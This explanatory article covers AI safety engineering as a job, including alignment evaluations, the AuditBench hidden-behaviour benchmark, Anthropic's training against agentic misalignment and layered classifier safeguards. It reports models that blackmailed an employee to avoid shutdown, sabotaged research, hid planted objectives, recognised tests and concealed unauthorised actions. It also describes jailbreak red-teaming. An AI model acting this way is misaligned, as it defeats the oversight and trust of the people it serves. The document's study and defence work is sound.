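# AI safety engineering as a job: the work, the employers and the labour market

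## What is an AI safety engineer, and how did the job arise?

An AI safety engineer's main job is the technical work of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe or testing whether they are safe. Most of that work is programming. Some engineers run experiments on AI models to learn how they behave. Others build filters and monitors for AI products in use, or assess systems for a regulator, an outside evaluator or a maker of cars, aircraft or medical devices. Employers advertise these jobs under many titles. The occupation took shape as a distinct line of work within AI research between roughly 2016 and 2021.

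### Alignment, safety and capability

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and testing whether it does. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary office-cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it sees no mess. The designer wants a clean office, but the robot can earn the same reward by switching off its vision or covering the mess with something it cannot see through. An engineer who works on alignment looks for a reward or training method that prevents this behaviour, and for tests that reveal it.

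AI safety is the wider aim of preventing harm from AI, whether from misaligned behaviour, misuse or ordinary failure. Building a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent is safety work, although the problem starts with the user. The term has broadened over time. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues noted that public discussion often used "AI safety" to mean preventing accidents, and they treated privacy, security and fairness as separate subjects. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda for machine learning (ML, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data), made alignment one of four parts of the field, alongside robustness, monitoring and systemic safety. Systemic safety deals with problems in the setting around a system, such as cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

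Capability work aims to make AI models do more, or do it better or more cheaply. One example is OpenAI's project to train a system to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Catherine Olsson, an engineer who later wrote an early guide to safety jobs, described her work on the project in an interview, *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). The system learned by playing against itself. Because it was always evenly matched with its copy, the score showed no progress, so Olsson's team played newer versions against older ones and tracked how the win rate changed. An engineer who tests a model for dangerous behaviour needs much the same skills. The two jobs differ in the purpose of the measurement, but people in the field disagree about how clearly those purposes can be distinguished.

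### How a language model is made

Much of today's safety engineering concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. A training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the fragment that actually came next more probable, and repeats this across trillions of fragments. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it has no consistent tendency to answer a question helpfully or refuse a dangerous one. Developers add those tendencies in a second stage, post-training. They first train the network on sample conversations of the kind they want. Then they have it produce answers,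 score each one, and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, a method called reinforcement learning.

The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs, or from people. People cannot grade every answer, so developers collect a sample of human choices between two answers and train a second network, a reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model then grades the answers. OpenAI's safety team tried learning from human choices in 2017 on a simulated one-legged robot. Daniel Ziegler, who joined the team the next year, told Wiblin and Harris that it is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, but that the robot learned to do one from a few hundred human choices. As with the cleaning robot, the weakness is that training strengthens whatever earns a high score, and the score is only a proxy for what the developers want.

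### Who does the work

A research scientist usually chooses the question and leads the project, and a research engineer builds the models and runs the experiments that answer it. A software engineer on a safety team supplies the tools they both use. *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), Olsson's guide for the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, listed one such software engineering vacancy at OpenAI. The job included work on interfaces through which people take part in training a model, and the advertisement did not ask for machine learning experience. Safety engineers in regulated industries belong to an older profession, whose members work out how a braking system or an infusion pump could fail and show that the danger is acceptably small.

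The older profession's methods carry over only in part because, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains, software safety engineering relies on a control structure that people have explicitly programmed. Nobody wrote the rules that determine which requests a language model refuses. Its behaviour depends on billions of parameters, and engineers have to run experiments to find out what it will do. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, still treats software engineering as an example to follow. Its undated statement of principles, *We want AI to benefit the world*, compares its safety teams' methods with established practices for security and reliability.

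Job titles in AI research are a poor guide to what people do each day. Ziegler estimated that perhaps 75% of a machine-learning researcher's work is the same as an engineer's: writing new models, running experiments, tuning them and fixing bugs. Olsson said a title approximates the strengths a person arrives with. Andy Jones (2021) reported in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that the AI company Anthropic made no hard distinction between engineers and researchers, and that one of its purest researchers had spent a week rewriting a protocol that programs use to call one another. The company advertised for "security engineers" and "infrastructure engineers" because the people it liked tended to call themselves that. Researchers and engineers still differ in authority. Ziegler mostly implemented research scientists' ideas, though he chose many of the next experiments himself. According to 80,000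 Hours' career review *AI safety technical research*, the vast majority of research leads have a doctorate.

The label "safety" is also unreliable. In 2018 Google's AI research arm had no team called a safety team, but Olsson worked there on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person would still label them correctly but a classifier gets them wrong. According to a summary reproduced in Bensinger's *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*, the DeepMind researcher Pushmeet Kohli held that alignment and robustness problems turn up everywhere in machine learning, which blurs the line between safety research and the rest of the field. Conversely, Olsson warned that a job can merely "rhyme" with the problems a person cares about and contribute nothing to solving them.

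### From a theorists' concern to the first safety teams

In the 2000s a few theorists at small institutes studied the risk that advanced AI might escape human control. These institutes included the Singularity Institute in California, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The theorists worked mainly with philosophical argument and mathematics, and engineers had little to build because the systems under discussion did not exist. The field stayed small for a long time. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put each institute's annual budget at about $1 million. At the end of that year, 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015) reported that some organisations had more trouble finding people to hire than raising funds.

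*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave engineers practical work by describing five faults that could arise in ordinary machine learning and proposing experiments on each. It set superintelligent machines aside because discussion of them easily becomes speculative. Its authors came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, already knew the theorists, having met MIRI in 2013 to discuss its strategy, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

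A badly chosen objective produces some of these faults. The cleaning robot may knock over a vase because nothing in its reward mentions vases (a negative side effect), or it may hide a mess instead of clearing it (reward hacking). In other cases the objective is right but impractical to check often. The robot should throw out stray sweet wrappers and put aside stray phones, but it can only occasionally ask the owners (scalable oversight). Other faults arise from learning. A robot that experiments with mopping should never try a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

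Problems like that of the vase call for engineering because choosing among possible solutions takes experiments, which someone has to program. A designer could penalise the robot for how far the room has changed from its starting state, but the robot would then also resist changes that other people make. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing may be harmful if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

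Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a milestone and pointed to its empirical focus. But the paper illustrated its five problems with a fictional robot. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the problems with real cases to look for difficulties that the original list leaves out.

According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, OpenAI's safety work also picked up pace in 2016. Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega joined DeepMind's safety group as research scientists in the same period. Business Insider reported the appointments but could not establish when the group had formed. OpenAI's safety team had no research engineer until Ziegler arrived in 2018. He took over programming from Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, two of the team's researchers, so they could spend more time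 on the ideas.

### The case for engineers

Olsson's guide appeared in November 2018 as a companion to the interview. She observed that coding experiments suit some questions in AI safety better than abstract mathematics, so safety teams were hiring programmers. She wrote that candidates needed a bachelor's degree in a technical subject or comparable experience, the ability to pass a Google software engineering interview, an interest in safety and, usually, a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. They did not need a doctorate, and some vacancies did not require machine learning either. For those that did, she expected at least 200 hours of practice beyond the basics, and she advised newcomers to spend them rebuilding published algorithms and finding the bugs.

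Ziegler was her worked example. He took the advice of Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, and spent about six weeks reading 20 to 30 papers on reinforcement learning and reproducing a handful of their algorithms, which took two to ten days each. He then interviewed and got the job. The guide describes his earlier knowledge of machine learning as basic, but he had studied computer science at MIT and begun a doctorate in machine learning at Stanford. His case is therefore good evidence that a strong programmer could skip the doctorate, but only weak evidence that an average programmer could.

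Three years later Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, made the stronger claim that a shortage of great engineers was holding safety research back. Jones argued that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was probably not the threat that safety researchers feared, but might already contain some of the faults they expected in later systems. Researchers could now study those faults and try to fix them, instead of only predicting them. These experiments needed custom software of hundreds of thousands to millions of lines, and few people in AI safety had learned to manage such projects. Even a first prototype took serious engineering, so researchers could no longer just sketch an idea and pass it to an engineer to tidy up.

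Jones suggested that anyone thinking of applying consider whether they could, given a few weeks, write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine-learning library such as PyTorch. The list of other welcome traits included experience with large distributed systems and ease with research papers, but not a doctorate, and several of Anthropic's engineers had one or none of these traits.

The essay was also an advertisement. Six days later, Jones described it as a "long-form pitch for the role" in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic* (2021), a message to a mailing list for women in machine learning. Jones gave no figures for the shortage, only Anthropic's own experience and conversations with several other organisations. Commenters on the essay on the forum LessWrong noted that Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, had received 500 applications for 30 places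 on a training programme, which complicates the claim of a shortage because it shows that many people were willing. When another reader asked why the many software engineers at community meetups did not fill the gap, the reply was that some had not heard of the need, that many lacked experience with numerical and distributed systems, and that Anthropic wanted "very, very good software engineers". A year later, Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) extended the appeal to designers, product managers and others who make software products.

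Published careers advice moved in the same direction. 80,000 Hours regards AI risk as one of the world's most pressing problems and wants more people to work on it, so its reviews are better evidence of what insiders recommended than of what the labour market needed. Its 2015 review of software engineering presented large technology firms as places to build skills and earn money for charity. Its February 2022 replacement put direct work first, on AI safety or at other high-impact organisations. Summaries of both reviews are in the edit history of the *Software engineering* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. In the same month, 80,000 Hours added a note to Olsson's guide saying that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than in 2018 and that newcomers could manage with less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied. In August 2026 it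 still told strong software engineers that they could apply immediately for jobs running experiments, even without a machine learning background, but it warned that a shortage of managers made these jobs hard to get.

### Where the engineers work

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose models. They employ engineers to study those models and to guard the products built on them. Some non-profits also do safety work. METR evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research looks for ways to prevent a model from causing harm even if it is unsafe. Governments have their own testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. 80,000 Hours names MIT, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as universities that do safety research, which professors often lead alongside their teaching. Banks and makers of cars,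 aircraft and medical devices need engineers who can show that an AI component meets the rules for the product or service that contains it.

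## What do alignment engineers at AI companies do?

Alignment engineers at AI companies run experiments on how a model behaves, and use the results to change the model's training or to document its risks. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment*, an undated job advertisement, describes the ideal recruit as someone who can turn a vague question about a model's behaviour into a hypothesis, build a test or a change in training, run the experiment and decide what the evidence supports. The advertisement covers both research engineers and research scientists, as does Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, also undated. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) offers posts as a research scientist or a software engineer, depending on the applicant's background. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people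 at most intellectual tasks.

The companies divide the work differently. Anthropic's *Alignment* web page lists one group of activities for training Claude and another for testing and overseeing it. Google DeepMind has more sub-teams. Some look for the causes of misalignment in its Gemini models, simulate risks that future systems may bring, or build controls for the company's own AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a code editor to carry out tasks by themselves. Others study how to train systems more capable than people, or advise executives on risk. Published projects are a better guide to the daily work than job advertisements, which describe what an employer hopes to hire for.

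### Kinds of alignment work

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To learn how often a model flatters its users, for example, an engineer might generate a few hundred conversations that invite flattery and write a program that feeds each one to the model. A second language model then scores the replies against written instructions, because people could not read them all. The team can compare the rate of flattery across versions of the model. The grader can make mistakes, so engineers must check its scores. Sample projects at Anthropic include writing scripts that generate test questions and building tools to measure the effectiveness of new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. OpenAI also wants people to work on qualities that are subjective, depend on context and are hard to measure.

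An evaluation may find nothing because the model is sound or because the test is poor. To check the test, engineers can deliberately train a flaw into a model and see whether the test detects it. Researchers call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. Another of Anthropic's sample projects is to train language models to defeat the company's own safety techniques and measure how often the models succeed. This work shows which methods detect or withstand a known flaw.

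Other engineers try to remove faults that ordinary training has left behind. They change the sample conversations, simulated tasks or scoring used in post-training, train a new version, and run the same evaluations on both versions. One of OpenAI's aims is calibration, which means that a model expressing 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. OpenAI also wants experiments on how alignment changes with scale. An engineer tests models that differ in computing power, data or length of task, and fits a curve to the results. A reliable curve would help the company predict how a larger model will behave before paying to train it.

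Grading and training both depend on somebody being able to recognise good work, which is difficult when a model writes a long program or a proof that few people could check. Scalable oversight is research into helping people judge work they could not check alone. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both study a method called debate, in which two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge who could not have solved the problem picks the more convincing case. Researchers hope that a judge can follow an objection to a bad argument even if they could not have found the flaw themselves. An engineer builds the system in which the models argue and learn from the verdicts, then measures whether judges are right more often with debate than without it. Some of the work is interface design, and OpenAI looks for people who can build tools for displaying and collecting data.

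Interpretability means working out what a model is doing from its internal activity. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which people can't read directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into sentences. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Because the training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, the researchers checked their main findings with other methods before relying on them.

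Before a company releases a model, engineers combine several of these methods in an alignment assessment. They look for the model's most worrying tendencies and describe them in its system card, the developer's published report on the model's tests and known risks. At Anthropic, this work also includes writing safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and coordinating with outside evaluators. During the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it had recognised a test, although its written output did not mention one. Such cases matter because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will get a misleadingly good score.

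The advertisements also include duties only loosely related to alignment. Anthropic and Google DeepMind want engineers to build controls around deployed models. All three companies want AI systems to do some of the alignment research, and Anthropic lists work on whether models have welfare or moral status.

### Searching for a hidden flaw

In 2025 Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, and colleagues set up an exercise to see whether developers' tests would find an objective that a model had acquired in training without the developers' knowledge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes the design. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then investigated the model's behaviour, internal activity and training data.

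*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four investigating teams found the objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. The exercise showed that an audit can uncover an objective a model has learned to conceal. But it involved one model and one flaw, and only one team lacked the data, which is too few to show how much the data mattered. The result also applies better to a developer's own staff, who can search the training data, than to outsiders who can only talk to the model. The same people cannot repeat the exercise, because they now know the answer.

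Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, wanted a version that anyone could repeat. To find out which tools help an investigator most, they needed many flawed models instead of one, and investigators who would not remember the answer.

The researchers started with Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, and chose 14 behaviours to plant in it. One version flatters every user, another invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training one model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and another on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which evaluators had observed it. Many of the resulting models described their own flaw when asked, which made them too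 easy to investigate, so the researchers trained them further not to disclose it, using a weaker and a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment method.

Before the search began, the team confirmed that the models had the flaws. It ran each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its flaw and had another language model score the replies. Each of the 56 models showed its flaw more strongly than the original Llama did.

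The investigator was a program that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After producing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it had to submit ten guesses, and a separate model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The team compared 13 conditions and ran 16 investigations on each target model in each condition, for a total of 11,648.

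| What the investigator could use | Share of attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three special prompting techniques | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and one of the same techniques, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an existing automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that alters internal activity to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

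The prompting techniques were useful only when a helper model did much of the work. When the investigator had to use them itself, it never tried the technique in two thirds of the attempts that offered one. Other tools distracted it. The honesty tool often made targets admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Sometimes the evidence was good but the investigator misread it. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. A tool that reads internal activity pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

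Investigators' success depended heavily on how the team had trained the target model. Averaged across tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training. The rate fell to 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training, and on these no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. This is probably the most important finding for anyone choosing an auditing tool, because nobody knows which kind a model with a real hidden flaw would resemble. A company that tested its tools only on the easier models would trust them too much.

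Interpretability tools had mixed results. The five tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four points on models with the stronger concealment training. In the paper's best example of these tools helping, the investigator identified a model's hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts using chat alone, and in eight of 16 using a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable themes. But the researchers had developed their tools on a set of 12 models that included this one, so the result may overstate how well the tool would work on an unfamiliar model.

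The benchmark is easier than a real audit in some ways. The investigator knew there was a planted behaviour to find, and it had ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that a flaw planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than one that emerges gradually. The benchmark may be harder in other ways. Llama had quirks of its own, so an investigator could report a real problem and still fail because it was not the planted one. A stronger investigator might also make better use of the same tools.

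### Changing the training and measuring the effect

After finding a flaw in a model, engineers have to work out how to remove it. Anthropic had tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could do something harmful to reach a goal. In one scenario, a model working as an email agent learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models, like models from other companies, sometimes threatened to expose the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and changed its training.

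The researchers considered three explanations for the harmful behaviour. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded it by accident, or it might have been a side effect of training for other skills. The third possibility was that nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chat, so the model had learned little about how to act as an agent and fell back on patterns from pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. The researchers came to favour the third explanation, partly because harmful behaviour in one scenario was more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if some of the safety training applied only to a character called Claude.

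The team first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts they had generated, in which it resisted temptations like those in the test. The average rate of harmful behaviour across three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. The team then changed the examples so that the responses more often explained the ethical reasons for declining, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

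A set of quite different conversations did equally well with 3 million tokens, against 85 million in the largest set of temptations. In these conversations, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and Claude gives a careful answer in line with its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of alignment, even though the conversations never required the model itself to choose whether to do harm.

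The broader assessment matters because training on a test can improve the score without improving the model much. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on situations resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations unlike those in its training, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. To test whether such gains would last, they put several versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning, and the versions first trained on the documents kept their advantage. They also added descriptions of software tools that the model did not need to ordinary chat exercises. This produced a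 small but significant improvement on the dilemmas, which fits the view that safety training had been too narrow.

These before-and-after measurements were made under controlled conditions, so they are good evidence that the new data changed behaviour in the tests, but weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic designed the scenarios, trained the models and did the scoring. Kutasov and colleagues do not know exactly why the documents work, and they do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on Anthropic's tests of this kind, but the researchers acknowledge that the tests may miss some harmful behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later reported four other failures in frontier models from new scenarios, including sabotaging code and assisting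 fraud.

### The engineering behind the results

Much of the work in such a project goes into producing data. A model given the same request thousands of times tends to write much the same document each time. To avoid this, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list about a hundred kinds of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divide each into narrower kinds, which gave several thousand categories. Claude then wrote several documents for each category, and a fresh copy of Claude reviewed and rewrote every one. The instructions banned common names such as Chen and Johnson to stop them recurring. The finished collection contained more than 300 million tokens.

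Engineers also need to know which steps of a pipeline are worth keeping. They usually find out by ablation, which means removing one step and measuring what happens. To produce the advice conversations, Claude drafted a user's question, revised it, answered it and then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution at hand. The rate of harmful behaviour was 2% without the question revision, which was within the margin of error of the full process, and 19% without the answer rewrite. An engineer who had to save time or money could therefore cut the question revision.

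Experiments of this size need many computers working together. Anthropic values experience with Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster of machines, and with large codebases that many people edit. A related job at Google DeepMind, advertised as *Research Engineer, Responsibility Engineering, DeepMind*, includes building the systems that train and run models for evaluation and that track their safety over time. Non-profits need similar skills. The Center for AI Safety's *Research Engineer* job, since filled, combined experiments on language models with building tools to train and evaluate them on the organisation's own cluster.

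Computing time is expensive, so engineers look for ways to use less of it. For each planted behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a small set of additional parameters and left Llama's original 70 billion unchanged. When they adjusted a tool, they used a quick automatic check to estimate whether its output contained useful clues, and ran the full test of thousands of investigations only on the better designs. The team published its models, training data and code, so other researchers can repeat the comparison or add a tool of their own.

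Repeated attempts also help to separate a real effect from chance, because language models choose their words partly at random and an investigator can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If the investigator's true success rate on a model is 50%, the standard error over 16 attempts (roughly, how far the measured rate is likely to be from the true one) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16), or 12.5 percentage points. Each condition in *AuditBench* covered 896 attempts across the 56 models, so the standard error of a rate near 35.5% is at most 1.6 points. The differences of a point or less between chat alone and the unaided prompting techniques could therefore be due to chance. The gains of 16 points or more with a helper model are much too large to be due to chance, although they might be smaller or larger with a different set of planted behaviours.

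Repeating a test does not reduce other errors, so engineers have to design a check for each. A new dataset might work better only because it is larger, so Kutasov and colleagues repeated some comparisons with every dataset cut to 8,000 transcripts, and got similar results. A model might have read about the blackmail test during pretraining, so they used models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published it. A model might also learn to recite the constitution without acting on it, so they compared the models' knowledge of the document with their behaviour. Models that knew it better tended to do better on the blackmail test. This check also revealed a remaining problem, which was that the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

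A scoring tool can itself be misaligned. Kutasov and colleagues tried to select good training examples with the reward model Anthropic used at the time, but this worked less well than a simple filter that removed harmful actions, probably because the reward model's scores were also a poor guide to how an agent should behave in these dilemmas.

### How priorities change

Alignment teams revise their plans as models change, sometimes within a year. Anthropic's interpretability team spent most of its history on a long-term project to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts that people can interpret and describing how those parts interact. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work now or within 6 to 18 months. Its engineers look for misaligned behaviour that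 a model's written output does not reveal, and trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. They still do some basic research on how models reason and how training generalises.

One reason for the change is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to oversee it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and engineers can search this text for signs of trouble. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models write down less of their reasoning, engineers have more need of methods that examine activations directly.

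Recent incidents have also created work. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to hide actions that their instructions did not allow. Somebody has to find out why the model acted as it did and explain the cause to the public. Anthropic's interpretability team has recently spent much of its effort on these investigations.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working directly on practical problems and measuring its progress by experiment. The company's July 2026 advertisement reflects this change, with tasks such as investigating why a model misbehaved and detecting when a model has recognised a test.

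It is less certain whether interpretability tools are ready for this work. In *AuditBench*, the best prompting tools beat all the interpretability tools. But the benchmark used an older model with planted flaws, while Lindsey's argument is about newer models that reveal less in their output, so the result does not refute it. The tools have also improved since then. The method that turns activations into sentences appeared three months after *AuditBench*. In a separate test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it to automated investigators examining a deliberately misaligned model. Investigators with the method did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the model's training data, which the human teams had relied on in 2025.

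## How do engineers keep deployed models safe?

Alignment training makes a model less likely to cause harm, but it does not rule harm out, and some users try to get round the training. Companies therefore add safeguards to each deployed model, which are filters, monitors and rules that limit the damage. Engineers on the production side of AI safety build and run these safeguards.

A research project can end with evidence that a method works, but a production engineer has to keep the method working on every request without spoiling the product. MATS Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that frontier AI companies treat research and production engineering as separate roles. A production fix has to be fast and cheap, and it has to make the model less harmful without making it worse at following instructions,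 writing code or getting facts right. In its job advertisement *Software Engineer, API Safety*, OpenAI asks for engineers who can balance risk against delay, reliability and the convenience of outside developers who build on its models.

Engineers have to balance safety against usefulness, speed and cost. A filter that blocked every mention of poison would stop some poisoners, but it would also block pharmacists and worried parents. A second large model could check each answer more carefully, but users would wait longer and the company would have to pay to run two models.

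### Turning a policy into a filter

The work starts with a written policy on what the model may help with. A ban on "dangerous chemistry" is too vague for a program to apply, so the policy has to specify which requests are allowed and which are forbidden. For example, it might allow questions about how a nerve agent harms the body but forbid instructions for making one.

Engineers then need examples to train a classifier, a model that scores how likely a conversation is to break the policy. Real harmful conversations are rare, so engineers use a language model to write many invented conversations, some that break the policy and some that only come close. They also choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more harm but blocks more innocent people. Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) lists producing this synthetic data and finding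 realistic test cases among the duties.

Some of the job is ordinary software development. Engineers in OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* role build internal web tools that policy writers and researchers use to label data and examine cases where a model went wrong, particularly in conversations about mental health. The tools are meant to shorten the time between finding a fault and fixing it. Applicants need at least five years of engineering experience, but don't need any in machine learning.

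### Why one filter is not enough

Suppose people have 10 million conversations a day with a model, and 100 of them are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, 99.9% of its flags would be correct. In live traffic, it would flag 95 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

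Engineers can reduce false flags by sending every flagged conversation to a second, more careful filter. For example, the second filter might keep 90% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first filter | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
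| Flagged by both filters | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

To match this, a single filter would have to wrongly flag no more than one harmless conversation in 100,000. The second filter can also be slow and expensive to run, because it reads only about one conversation in a thousand. However, the system now misses 14 or 15 harmful conversations a day instead of five. Engineers can catch some of these by lowering the first filter's threshold, since a false alarm at that stage only leads to another check.

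The calculation assumes that the second filter does not repeat the first one's mistakes. If both reacted to the word "poison", the second would also flag most of the first one's false alarms. Engineers therefore look for layers that make different mistakes.

The share of correct flags also determines what a company can do with them. A small team could read 186 conversations a day, but not 10,000. Even at 46%, a system that automatically banned every flagged user would mostly ban innocent people. But human reviewers who expect false alarms may dismiss real ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

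### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published measurements of a real system of this kind, which it built mainly to stop people from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which was trained on examples that a model generated from a set of written rules, or "constitution". This version increased the computing needed to run Claude by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

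Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The older design had one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's reply, and attackers could make the request and the reply each look harmless on its own. The researchers first replaced both classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the request while the model is still writing. This worked better but used 50% more compute. They then added a first classifier that needs less compute and passes only about 10% of traffic on to the second.

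The last step was to replace the classifier that needed less computation with a linear probe. A probe takes the activations that the model has already computed, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe needs only about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

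Each training label applied to a whole conversation, but the probe had to score the conversation as it unfolded. Ordinary training would teach the probe to score an innocent opening as harmful if a harmful request followed. The researchers gave most weight to the points where the probe's harm scores were highest, so that it could still score the opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens to stop one odd word from causing a refusal.

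When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The system then calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

In tests on recorded attacks, a probe and a classifier worked better together than either did alone. Their scores also agreed less closely than those of two ordinary classifiers, which suggests they made different mistakes.

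Anthropic tested each design by offering rewards to people who could find a single method of getting forbidden answers to eight questions. The table counts a weakness as serious if the method got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Refusals in live traffic |
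|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Request and reply read together | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

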